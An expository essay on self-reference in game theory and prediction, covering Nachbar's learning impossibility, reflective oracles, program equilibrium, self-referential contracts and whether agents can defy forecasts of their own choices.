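### Only good strategies need to be predictable

Norman's own reply to Nachbar is that players need to be able to predict only the play that results when both of them optimize. His example is a game with these payoffs, which are the same for both players:

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 0 | 2 |
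| First player: tails | 1 | 0 |

If the first player always shows heads, the second player's evil twin strategy is to always show heads too. Both then get 0 forever, which hurts the second player as much as the first. The second player could get 2 by switching to tails. If both players optimize and learn to predict each other, this will never happen, so being unprepared for it does the first player no harm. In matching pennies, by contrast, Odd gains whatever Even loses, so the evil twin is a best response and Even does have to be prepared for it.

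Norman turns this into a test that compares two payoffs. The first is the most a player can get by picking an action when the opponent then replies in their own interest, choosing the reply that is worst for the player if several are equally good for the opponent. The second is what the player can secure by randomizing. In the game above, the first player gets 2 by choosing heads but can secure only 2/3 by randomizing. In matching pennies, the two payoffs are −1 and 0.

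Norman uses MM* for the class of games in which the first figure is lower for both players. In these games, a version of Nachbar's conflict remains for sufficiently impatient players, even if only optimal play has to be learnable. The class includes matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, but not battle of the sexes or coordination games in general, though Nachbar's theorem covers many of them.

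Norman proves that if the players' strategies are nearly optimal and they learn to predict the play that those strategies produce, they eventually play approximately as in an equilibrium. A game outside MM* doesn't necessarily meet these conditions, so he gives examples that do. In one, two players want to choose the same action, and each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of past periods. If this number is large enough, they can begin with a uniform belief over all such strategies. Some nearly optimal strategies in this set eventually randomize until the players' actions match, and then keep repeating the match. The players learn to predict this play. They might not learn to do so if their actions never matched, but under these strategies that has probability zero.

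A uniform belief favours no particular equilibrium, so this example is good evidence against the suspicion that learning succeeds only when the players' beliefs were coordinated from the start. But the players must know a limit on each other's memory, because without one, strategies that have looked alike so far could differ in new ways forever.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this approach to AI agents that sample a strategy from their beliefs about the opponent and respond to it, rather than maximizing expected payoff exactly. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to equilibrium play. The proof assumes that the game is outside MM* and that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, so it doesn't remove the difficulty that Nachbar found in matching pennies.

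### The set of all strategies

In standard set theory, all the strategies form a set, and none of these results contradicts that. The set contains a best response to every belief, so no good strategy lies outside it. The results show instead that the players cannot predict every strategy in the set.

Smaller sets are incomplete in a way that resembles bounded extensibility. If a set is countable, a belief can give positive probability to each of its members, which makes the set learnable. In matching pennies, a diverse countable set therefore lacks best responses to that belief. If we add pure best responses, together with the variants needed to keep the set diverse, the enlarged set is still countable, so it lacks best responses to any belief that gives each of its members positive probability. As with lists of behaviours, we can repeat this until ω₁, when there may no longer be a belief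 that makes the set learnable.

The results therefore support the claim that lists of strategies are incomplete, for certain games and certain kinds of list. In these cases the claim has a practical meaning that it lacked for plans in general, since a player who prepares only for the strategies on a list may face an opponent with good reason to use another. The results do not show that a true claim about all strategies can later become false. "I can learn to predict any strategy my opponent might use" may be true of the strategies a player has in mind, but if "any strategy" means every possible strategy, the claim was already false before the game began.

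## The view that a set of plans can include those that refer to it

If we add best responses to a set of strategies, we then need best responses to the enlarged set. We could avoid this by starting with a set that already contains plans about its own members. The set of partial programs is an example. A list of them can include its own diagonal program, but that program never acts in the situation where it refers to itself. An agent that has to make a choice needs a plan that does act there. One solution is a device that every plan can consult about any plan in the set, including itself. Another is to let plans depend on the texts of other plans.

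### Players who run each other's programs

Suppose Even and Odd, the players in matching pennies, are programs with unlimited time and a copy of each other's code. Even could try to predict Odd by running Odd's code. But if Odd begins by running Even's code, each run starts another, and neither player ever shows a coin.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, explain that if the programs don't randomize, no other method of prediction would work, since the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

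A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because players who used it would no longer be ordinary programs, and the device cannot in general determine whether programs that use it halt.

Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a device that can, which they call a reflective oracle. Programs may flip coins and may query the oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks in effect whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself query the same oracle. If M is certain to return either 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

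- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer can be either, and the oracle may choose it at random.

For an agent at a fork, 1 can stand for left and 0 for right.

### The diagonal program

Let M be the program that queries the oracle about M with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem lets M use its own code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

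1. Suppose 1 − q is greater than 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 1, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is less than 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 0, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. Suppose 1 − q is exactly 1/2. Then q = 1/2, and the third rule allows this.

So every reflective oracle answers this query with 0 or 1 at random, each with probability 0.5, and M returns each value with the same probability. A different threshold doesn't bring the contradiction back. If M uses p = 0.3, the same reasoning shows that M returns 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

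Players can also use the oracle in matching pennies. Suppose that Even asks it whether Odd is more likely than not to show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Odd asks the same question about Even and does the opposite. If Odd showed heads more than half the time, Even would always show heads, so Odd would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Odd showed heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. Odd must therefore show heads exactly half the time, and so must Even, as in the game's only equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

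Lawvere's form of the diagonal argument helps explain why the construction fails here. The argument needs a rule that changes every entry in the table. Swapping left and right does this if every entry is a definite action. But if the entries are probabilities of going left, the swap turns p into 1 − p, which leaves 1/2 unchanged. Some rules do change every probability, such as going left for certain if the entry is at most 1/2 and right for certain otherwise. However, a program with the oracle can't carry out this rule, because the oracle's answer may be random when the entry is exactly 1/2.

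### Why reflective oracles exist

The oracle must answer all queries consistently, including those about programs that query it about other programs. To show that this is possible, we start with arbitrary guesses for the probability that each program returns 1 and the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. We then revise all the guesses together.

- **Queries.** For a query about M and p, the revised probability of answering 1 is 1 if the guess for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the guess equals p, any probability is permitted.
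- **Programs.** The revised guess for a program depends on its next step. If the program returns an output, the guess becomes 1 or 0 accordingly. If it flips a coin or queries the oracle, the guess becomes the average of the guesses for the two ways it might continue, weighted by their probabilities.

A reflective oracle is a set of guesses that is one of its own permitted revisions. Such a set exists by Ky Fan's 1952 version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires, among other things, that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted. Randomization is essential for this, because an oracle restricted to definite answers could answer only 0 or 1 when a guess equals p, not a mixture of the two.

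*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the oracle to programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat it as returning 1 with any probability from 0.2 to 0.5, as long as it does so consistently. Every program text then determines a plan that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. No ordinary program can fill all the gaps in the list of partial programs, but a reflective oracle can, because it isn't an ordinary program and its answers may be random.

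Leike and colleagues also show that an ordinary program can approximate one of these oracles. The program builds tables of approximate answers, covering one query, then two, and so on, with increasing precision. Whenever it can't extend a table consistently, it goes back and tries another. The answers converge, but there is no general way to tell when they are close to their final values. Functions that can be approximated this way are called limit-computable.

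### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to construct a set of policies, their word for strategies, that contains every computable policy. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes an agent's expected reward under the agent's belief about its environment, which may include other agents that use the oracle. They prove that the set contains a Bayes-optimal policy for every belief over the whole class of such environments, provided that a program can approximate the belief's probabilities from below.

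The proof has two main parts. First, a program with the oracle can make the predictions that follow from such a belief, even though the belief covers every environment that a program with the oracle can produce. The agent can therefore estimate the values of going left and going right as precisely as it likes.

Estimates alone don't tell the agent what to do, because if the two values are equal, no finite precision will show this. Instead, the agent queries the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability

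(value of left − value of right + 1) / 2,

using 1/2 as the threshold. If left is worth 0.7 and right is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

Agents of this kind can thus have beliefs with a grain of truth about one another, but they may still do badly if they don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent in Even's position repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the agent in Odd's position always shows heads. Even wins two thirds of the periods and Odd wins one third, although each could easily win more. But each may be nearly certain that if it departs from its routine, it will get nothing ever again, so it never departs and never finds out that this is false. Agents can avoid this problem by using Thompson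 sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1.

Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the problem in Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game in which players know their own payoffs. They supply one by constructing a particular strategy within the set. For each member of the set, this strategy gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A player who uses it to make predictions can learn to predict any opponent from the set. If all players do so and respond optimally, their play eventually approximates an equilibrium. The 2025 paper also extends the oracle to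 more than two actions and to players with different available actions.

It also explains how the set avoids Nachbar's theorem. The set doesn't meet the part of Nachbar's diversity condition that requires a matching pure strategy for every randomizing one. Wyeth and colleagues show this with the following strategy:

in period n, query whether program n is more likely than not to take action 1, and do the opposite of the answer.

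This diagonal strategy differs from every pure strategy in the set, but it is also in the set because a program with the oracle can carry it out. If it is program k, then in period k it queries the oracle about itself and takes each action with probability 1/2.

Players in matching pennies come to randomize, even though optimal strategies never need to. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this is because the set of plans may not include the deterministic best responses. The set contains at least one best response to each suitable belief, but not necessarily all of them.

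Another application is to agents that predict their own actions. Such an agent chooses its next action using a forecast of what it will do afterwards, instead of planning all its later actions. Earlier work had assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered possible, and the oracle provides a set of policies for which this assumption holds. Gaifman's principle would allow such forecasts, since they concern the agent's future choices and not its present one.

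### One oracle for everyone

The main weakness of this solution is that all the players must use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other, as seen from the driver's seat. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but each corresponds to a different reflective oracle. If one driver uses an oracle on which both keep left, and the other uses one on which both keep right, they crash even though each makes a consistent prediction.

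Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They think it makes more sense for one agent to use the same oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

Foster and Young used random changes to the payoffs to rule out exact indifference. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value, because the way it completes programs that never stop affects the players' beliefs. The players don't have to agree on an equilibrium beforehand, but the shared oracle already coordinates their beliefs very closely. That coordination is open to a milder form of the complaint against sets that contain only the strategies of a single equilibrium.

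### Contracts that depend on contracts

Plans can also refer to each other without an oracle if agents write them down and show them to each other. Economists have studied this for contracts. One of their examples is a Pennsylvania tax rule that exempts workers who live in another state if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal agreement exempts the residents of any state that has a reciprocal agreement, so the definition uses the term it defines. Spelling it out gives "exempt residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts …", without end.

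In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) found a general way to write such contracts. The 2009 working version explains why ordinary wording is not good enough. Suppose two firms each promise to set a high price if the other does, and otherwise to sell at cost. They could keep their promises by both setting high prices or by both selling at cost, so the contracts don't determine what happens. If each firm instead promises to charge less than the other, they can't both keep their promises.

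Celik and Peters (2014) note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several other papers avoid the regress by restricting the contracts available. For example, an economist could add a special "reciprocal" contract to a list of ordinary ones. Peters and Szentes object that this restricts the players' options in order to get the desired outcome.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, takes a simpler approach, based on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Consider a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair is the first player's:

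| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other. Suppose that both submit this one:

if the two programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

The programs are the same, so both players cooperate and get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium, even though each player would do better to defect if the other's action were fixed.

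There is no regress because each program compares the two programs' texts and never runs the other program. Tennenholtz also uses a programming language without loops, so every program must stop.

The drawback is that the program treats plans as different if their texts differ. If one player adds an idle step to the program, the other player's program defects, even though the two programs would otherwise behave the same way. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle". They instead study programs that run each other, which treat two programs alike if they act alike. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) also starts from Tennenholtz's program.

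### How a contract can mention itself

Peters and Szentes write contracts in the language of arithmetic. Every text in this language has its own number, its Gödel code. A contract is a function that takes the code of the other player's contract and returns an action. The function must be definable, meaning that some formula is true of a code and an action exactly when the function returns that action for that code. Any two definable contracts therefore determine what both players do.

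A reciprocal contract has to mention its own code. We can't write a number into the contract and hope it is the contract's code, because changing the number changes the text and therefore the code. The following method solves this problem.

1. Write a template with a blank, x: "Cooperate if the code of the other contract is the code of the text we get by taking text number x and filling its blank with x. Otherwise, defect."
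2. The template is itself a text, so it has a code. Call this code g.
3. Fill the template's blank with g, and call the resulting contract r. Under r, a player cooperates if the other contract is the text we get by taking text number g and filling its blank with g.
4. Text number g is the template, and filling its blank with g gives r. Under r, then, a player cooperates with anyone who offers r and defects against everyone else.

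This closely resembles the proof of Kleene's recursion theorem, which also applies a program to its own number. If both players offer r, both get 3, and a player who offers any other contract gets at most 1. Another equilibrium is for both players to offer the contract "always defect".

The general result is what economists call a folk theorem. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to when the player knows their actions and makes the best reply. Peters and Szentes prove that if everyone knows everyone's payoffs and nobody randomizes, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome of the contracting game if and only if every player gets at least their minmax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this value is 1, so contracts can support mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but not an outcome in which only one player cooperates, since that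 player gets 0. When players have private information, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

Two different contracts can also refer to each other. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, gives an example with two firms that can produce goods at no cost. A customer values one firm's good at 9 and the other's at 8.5, but only the customer knows which good they prefer. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the firms simply compete on price, they earn at most 2 between them. Each firm can offer a contract that sets a price of 9 for a customer who prefers its good and 10 otherwise, as long as the other firm offers the matching contract. If the other firm offers anything else, the price is zero. When both firms offer these contracts, they earn 9 between them. To write the contracts, Szentes uses two templates, each with two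 blanks, and fills the blanks with the codes of both templates. He concludes that the law should not allow firms to make contracts depend on other firms' contracts.

Self-reference also limits what a contract can do to an opponent. In matching pennies, Odd might want a contract that shows the opposite of whatever Even's contract shows. No definable contract does this against every opponent. Whatever contract Odd offers, Even can win by offering one that refers to its own code and commits Even to the side that Odd's contract shows in reply to it. Peters and Szentes prove a more general result by a similar diagonal argument. Szentes concludes that a punishment can depend on who deviated from an agreement, but not on how.

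Likewise, for any contract Even chooses, Odd has one that beats it. So every contract has a best reply in the set, but no contract wins against all of them. No pair of contracts is in equilibrium unless the players can randomize. This agrees with the folk theorem, because a player who knows the opponent's action can always win in matching pennies, and the players can't both win.

### Plans that these sets leave out

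The set of programs with an oracle and the set of definable contracts both contain plans about their own members, but neither contains every plan. The first avoids the diagonal construction because its programs don't always determine a definite action. It also relies on a reflective oracle, which no ordinary program can compute, though some can approximate one. Definable contracts always determine an action, but the diagonal rule is not a definable contract.

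For programs with an oracle, we can describe a missing plan as follows:

in situation n, go right if program n is more likely than not to go left there, and otherwise go left.

This plan never randomizes. Suppose program k followed it. If it were more likely than not to go left in situation k, it would be certain to go right; otherwise, it would be certain to go left. Both are impossible, so the plan is not in the set. The programs in the set can query the oracle, but they can't compute the exact probabilities of its answers. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a program can't use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem. If it could, it could compute the answers of a limit-computable oracle precisely enough to do the opposite of that oracle's prediction.

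A plan missing from one reflective oracle's set can be in another's. Wyeth and colleagues observe that when a program never halts, an oracle may complete it in any way, so for any plan, some reflective oracle gives a set that contains it. That set leaves out another plan, which we can describe with the same diagonal argument. No single oracle gives every plan, because there are uncountably many plans and only countably many programs. What counts as "all plans" therefore depends on what the agent can consult.

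The corresponding rule for contracts is this:

when you face a contract with code n, do the opposite of what that contract does when it faces a copy of itself.

If a definable contract followed this rule, it would do the opposite of what it does when facing a copy of itself. So the rule is not definable, even though it is clear in English. What a contract does depends on which formulas are true, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. We could add a word for "true in the old language" and write a contract that follows the rule for all the old contracts, but the enlarged language would have its own undefinable rule.

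Tarski's theorem also implies that a definable contract can't always require the other contract, whatever its wording, to describe a certain function. Peters and Szentes claim that it always can, and that this is an advantage over programs. For any sentence S of arithmetic, we can write a contract that acts like r if S is true and does the opposite if S is false. If a formula could pick out exactly the contracts that act like r, we could use it to define truth. A contract could instead accept any text that a given formal system proves equivalent to r, but it would reject some equivalent texts whose equivalence the system can't prove.

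Despite these gaps, the two constructions weaken the argument that Russell's vicious-circle principle rules out a totality of plans. Under this principle, no totality can contain members definable only in terms of that totality. The behavior of a program with the oracle may depend on any program in the set, and the oracle must satisfy a condition on all of them at once, yet standard mathematics proves that such oracles exist. A defender of the principle could object that the proof relies on the kind of definition the principle forbids. The approximating program that Leike and colleagues describe partly meets this objection because it works only with finite tables. But their proof that its search succeeds relies on the earlier existence theorem, so it does not fully answer someone who rejects that theorem.

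## Whether a plan can always do the opposite of what was predicted

A program that does the opposite of what a reflective oracle answers causes no contradiction, because the oracle can answer at random. A predictor that has to tell an agent which way the agent will go at a fork can't answer at random. If the agent always goes the other way, every forecast it hears will be false. Some philosophers have concluded that such an agent is unpredictable in principle. If they are right, "do whatever the predictor excludes" might name a plan that no predictor could include in a list.

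### Four ways to respond to a forecast

Suppose an agent at a single fork sees a forecast, either "left" or "right", before choosing. A plan must give an action for each forecast, so there are four plans.

| Rule | Screen shows "left" | Screen shows "right" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | L | L | "left" |
| Obeying | L | R | both |
| Reversing | R | L | neither |
| Always right | R | R | "right" |

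A forecast is a fixed point if it stays true after the predictor announces it to the agent. If f(P) is what the agent does after seeing the forecast P, a fixed point is a solution of the equation

P = f(P).

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use this equation and think it generally has no solution. But three of the four rules have a fixed point, which suggests otherwise. With three actions, 19 of the 27 rules have one, and the share stays above 63% however many actions there are. These counts don't measure how often real agents follow each rule, but they show that agents can respond to forecasts without making them all false. Someone could even read a complete and accurate account of their own future, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined, provided that every forecast in it was a fixed point.

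An agent that always goes left can see a correct forecast of its choice and still go left. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) focuses on "happy cases" like this, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Takács argues in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that no physical agent can predict its own decisions, because learning of the prediction changes the agent's brain and so can put the prediction out of date. Happy cases count against this argument, since an agent whose brain has changed may still act as predicted. If you hear a forecast that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, you may still see no reason to do anything else.

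Under the obeying rule, the predictor can make either forecast true by announcing it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives a similar example. If a machine has to answer the question "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?", then "yes" and "no" are both correct. If the question ends in "no" instead, both answers are wrong. Ismael thinks a decision is like an answer to the first question, because whatever you decide, it is true that you decide it.

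Only the reversing rule makes every announced prediction false. Ismael describes a box that follows this rule, flashing green when given the prediction "red" and red when given "green". Such a box is easy to build and doesn't need free will.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) proposed a test to show that people can do the opposite of what was predicted. Someone guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess. He then turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what a predictor who knew everything about him would have announced, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand. This answers a critic who might say that he couldn't have defied such a predictor.

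### Forecasts that give probabilities

Suppose instead that the forecast is a probability p that the agent will go left, and that the agent then goes left with probability f(p). If f is continuous, so that it never jumps as p changes, at least one forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. When p is 0, the difference f(p) − p is at least 0, because a probability can't be negative. When p is 1, the difference is at most 0, because a probability can't be greater than 1. Since the difference doesn't jump either, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

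In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point arguments to show that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. For example, suppose some voters like to support whoever seems to be behind, so a candidate with a predicted share p of the vote will get 0.7 − 0.25p. If a pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 55%, but a forecast of 56% would be correct.

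Scriven pointed out that this can fail if voters care mainly about who will win. Suppose a candidate would get 55% without a poll, but 10% of all voters would desert the candidate if the forecast were above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 45%, and any other forecast leads to 55%, so no forecast is correct. If only 3% of all voters deserted, a forecast of 52% would be correct, even though the result would still jump at 50%.

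Scriven added that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing how people would vote without a poll and how they respond to one, neither of which the voters know. A single voter rich enough to repeat the research could make an exact forecast wrong.

An individual's response to a forecast can also jump. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, a rebel who does something if a machine gives it a probability below 50% and refuses to do it otherwise. This makes every forecast wrong, as does Nachbar's similar strategy for repeated games.

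Without the jump, an agent cannot falsify every forecast. Scriven's rule for falsifying forecasts about frequencies has no jump. The agent chooses an option (100 − r)% of the time whenever the forecast is r%, which falsifies every forecast except 50%.

An agent that never randomizes goes left with probability 0 or 1, so its response to forecasts can be continuous only if it ignores them. The 1954 results therefore don't help with a single such agent if it reacts to forecasts. They can still apply to a large group of these agents, because the share that goes left can change gradually with the forecast.

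### Agents that work out the forecast for themselves

Scriven's main argument was that a predictor may not avoid this problem by keeping its forecast secret, because the agent might be able to work out the forecast without hearing it.

1. The agent cares more about falsifying the forecast than about anything else at stake in the choice.
2. The agent knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before having to choose.
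3. Suppose this information implies that the agent will go left. Then the agent works this out and goes right.
4. The predictor's information therefore implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

Scriven compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Learning more about people makes new predictions possible, but if they learn the same things about themselves, there will be new choices that nobody can predict.

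It doesn't help for the predictor to expect the agent to rebel and reverse the forecast in advance, because the agent would work that out too. However many times the predictor revises its forecast, the agent only has to duplicate the final one and do the opposite. Having several predictors is no more reliable. If two predictors make opposite forecasts at a fork, the agent can't falsify both, but neither predictor has any reason to think its own forecast is the correct one.

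Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the agent and the predictor can both do as much calculation as they need. The agent needs to do enough to duplicate the forecast. The predictor needs to do enough to reach a forecast, since otherwise its failure shows only that it needed a better computer. But how much calculation each one needs depends on how much the other does.

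A plan might not always be able to do the opposite of what was predicted. Suppose that the predictor and the agent each need more steps than the other can take to work out what the other will do. A predictor with a million steps can then forecast what an agent with a thousand steps will do, and the agent will run out of steps before it can duplicate the forecast. If the agent has two million steps, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. They can never both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. Even and Odd had a similar problem when they tried to run each other's code.

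Without the hidden premise, Scriven's argument still shows that for every predictor there could be an agent that it fails to predict, but not that there could be a single agent that every predictor fails to predict. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Scriven could have supposed that the agent can calculate for as long as it likes. But then the predictor presumably could too, and if they can't both finish, neither will ever stop calculating. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

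Results about computing time support their reply. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) mentions a program that can simulate any n²-step program in only about n to the power 2.0001 steps. A small advantage in speed can therefore be enough for a predictor. *Free Agency and Determinism* discusses a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd about programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit. Another program can predict all their decisions, but some predictions must take longer than the limit allows. It therefore needs a faster computer to predict every decision before it is made.

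### Predictors inside and outside the world

If the predictor has to announce its forecast, it no longer matters which side can calculate more. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time before a person votes in a referendum. The person sees the note and votes the other way. To do this, the voter needs only enough time to read one digit and respond, however much computing power the predictor has.

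The laws of nature may still determine everything that happens. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a forecast that will stay true. The voter then chooses 1. The predictor may know this in advance, but it can't announce it by writing 1, because the voter would then choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish embedded predictors, which are part of the universe, from an external predictor, which is not. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both the embedded predictor's forecast P and the agent's action A. An external predictor that knows the initial state and the laws can make its own forecast P* equal to A, because P* has no effect on anything in the universe. An embedded predictor is correct only if P itself equals A. This would happen with an agent that follows the obeying rule, but determinism doesn't guarantee it.

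A predictor inside the universe can still get most of this advantage. Astronomers can forecast Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. A forecast about a person can have almost as little effect on what they do if it stays in a sealed envelope until they have acted.

Ismael explains why an embedded predictor can't know enough to get the forecast right. In Newtonian physics, a collection of past events fixes what happens next only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and an observer inside the universe can never establish this. In special relativity, an influence too far away to reach the predictor before it makes its forecast can still reach the device it is predicting before that device acts.

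Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor might get complete and correct information by a lucky guess. If it then calculated correctly and announced the result, the device would still do the opposite. The objection seems right, so the predictor's ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Ismael also points out that the forecast is one of the causes of the device's action. The predictor has to allow for its own forecast, change it, allow for the new one, and so on. This applies both to lucky predictors and to the predictor that writes 0 while knowing that the answer will be 1.

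### The halting problem

In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Victor Gijsbers argues that the difficulty comes from computation and can arise even if the predictor keeps the forecast private or is outside the universe. As Takács explains the argument, an external predictor faces the same difficulty as an embedded one if something inside the universe can run the predictor's algorithm.

An agent can use a description of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem shows how a program can have, to run the prediction algorithm F on itself and then do the opposite of what F predicts. Any forecast F returns is then false, and if F never returns one, the agent never acts. Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem has the same structure. A program that can run its own checker can likewise do the opposite of the checker's result.

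Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem is about what a program will do given unlimited time, whereas the disputed forecasts are about an action at a known time. To predict which light will be on at noon, we only have to simulate the device until noon. The objection doesn't refute Gijsbers's argument, but it limits what follows from it. An agent that has to act by noon must finish running F before then. Scriven overlooked the possibility that F takes the agent too long to run, in which case the agent can't use it to do the opposite of what was predicted.

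According to Takács, Rummens replied to Gijsbers that the example is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents. A more basic reason to doubt that the halting problem explains every case is that the table of four rules contains an agent that defeats every announced forecast, although it calculates nothing and we can check all four rules at a glance.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves in a general setting that no predicting device can predict everything, even if the universe has only finitely many states and the device is more powerful than any ordinary computer. A second device may still be able to predict what the first can't. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) adds that two devices can't always predict each other if every combination of their settings is possible. If they could,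 we could set the first to copy the second's conclusion and the second to reverse the first's. The conclusion would then have to be its own opposite. The argument uses only the fact that "not" has no fixed point, so the devices don't have to be computers.

### The reversing rule on a list

The reversing rule, the third row in the table of four rules, is the diagonal plan for the first two rows. It is as easy to list as the other rules, like the contrary plan in the earlier example with a screen at each fork.

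A predictor can also describe this plan correctly by writing in a sealed envelope that the agent follows the reversing rule, the screen will show "left", and the agent will therefore go right. If the screen can also stay blank, each plan needs a third entry, which makes eight plans. The predictor can then leave the screen blank and put a true forecast in the envelope, whichever plan the agent follows.

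The predictor can't show this agent a forecast that is definite, true, and early enough for the agent to respond to, but it can meet any two of these requirements. For example, "left or right" is true and can be shown in time, but it isn't definite. If the agent has many possible actions, a forecast that rules out only one of them is nearly as uninformative.

Whether an agent can carry out the plan "do the opposite of what was predicted" depends on how the agent learns the prediction.

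| | The predictor announces the forecast | The predictor keeps the forecast secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The agent sees the forecast and understands it. | The agent knows the predictor's information and method. |
| **Timing** | The forecast arrives while the agent can still respond. | The agent works out the forecast before it has to act. |
| **Computing power** | The agent only has to swap two actions, and the predictor's power makes no difference. | The agent has to be able to duplicate the predictor's result. |

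Even a simple device can reliably do the opposite of a forecast only if its response fits what the forecast means. Syrakos points out that pressing a button counts as a prediction only because someone has given it that meaning. Suppose that pressing the green button turns on a red light, and pressing the red button turns on a green one. If the green button means "the light will be green" and the red button means "the light will be red", every prediction is false. If we swap the meanings, the same wiring makes every prediction true. A predictor can therefore keep an agent from deliberately defying its forecast by publishing it in encrypted form and releasing the key only after the agent has acted, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests.

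Gödel seems to have thought that agents who would reverse a perfect forecast never get to see one. According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he believed that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that "no mischievous person will learn it". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a similar suggestion, that the experiment with Bob would go wrong whenever anyone tried it. The paper finds this unsatisfactory because there is often no independent reason why a predictor and a rebel could never meet. More plausibly, they can meet, and the predictor then has no true forecast to announce.

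Rummens and Cuypers show why no agent could follow a plan that reverses every true forecast, including those in sealed envelopes or from an external predictor. If a forecast is true, the agent does what was forecast. To reverse it, the agent would have to do something other than what it does, so there is no such plan to add to a list.

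## What the missing plan costs a verifier

When plans are programs, an agent can reverse a prediction without seeing it, because its plan can include the predictor's method. The same problem arises for a verifier, which examines a plan before anyone carries it out and approves it if it follows a given rule. A plan can contain a copy of the verifier, work out the verdict, and break the rule only if the verifier approves.

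A sound verifier never approves a plan that breaks the rule it checks, and a complete verifier eventually approves every plan that follows the rule. For many rules no verifier is both, so every sound verifier never approves some plan that follows the rule. How much this matters depends on what we lose by not using that plan.

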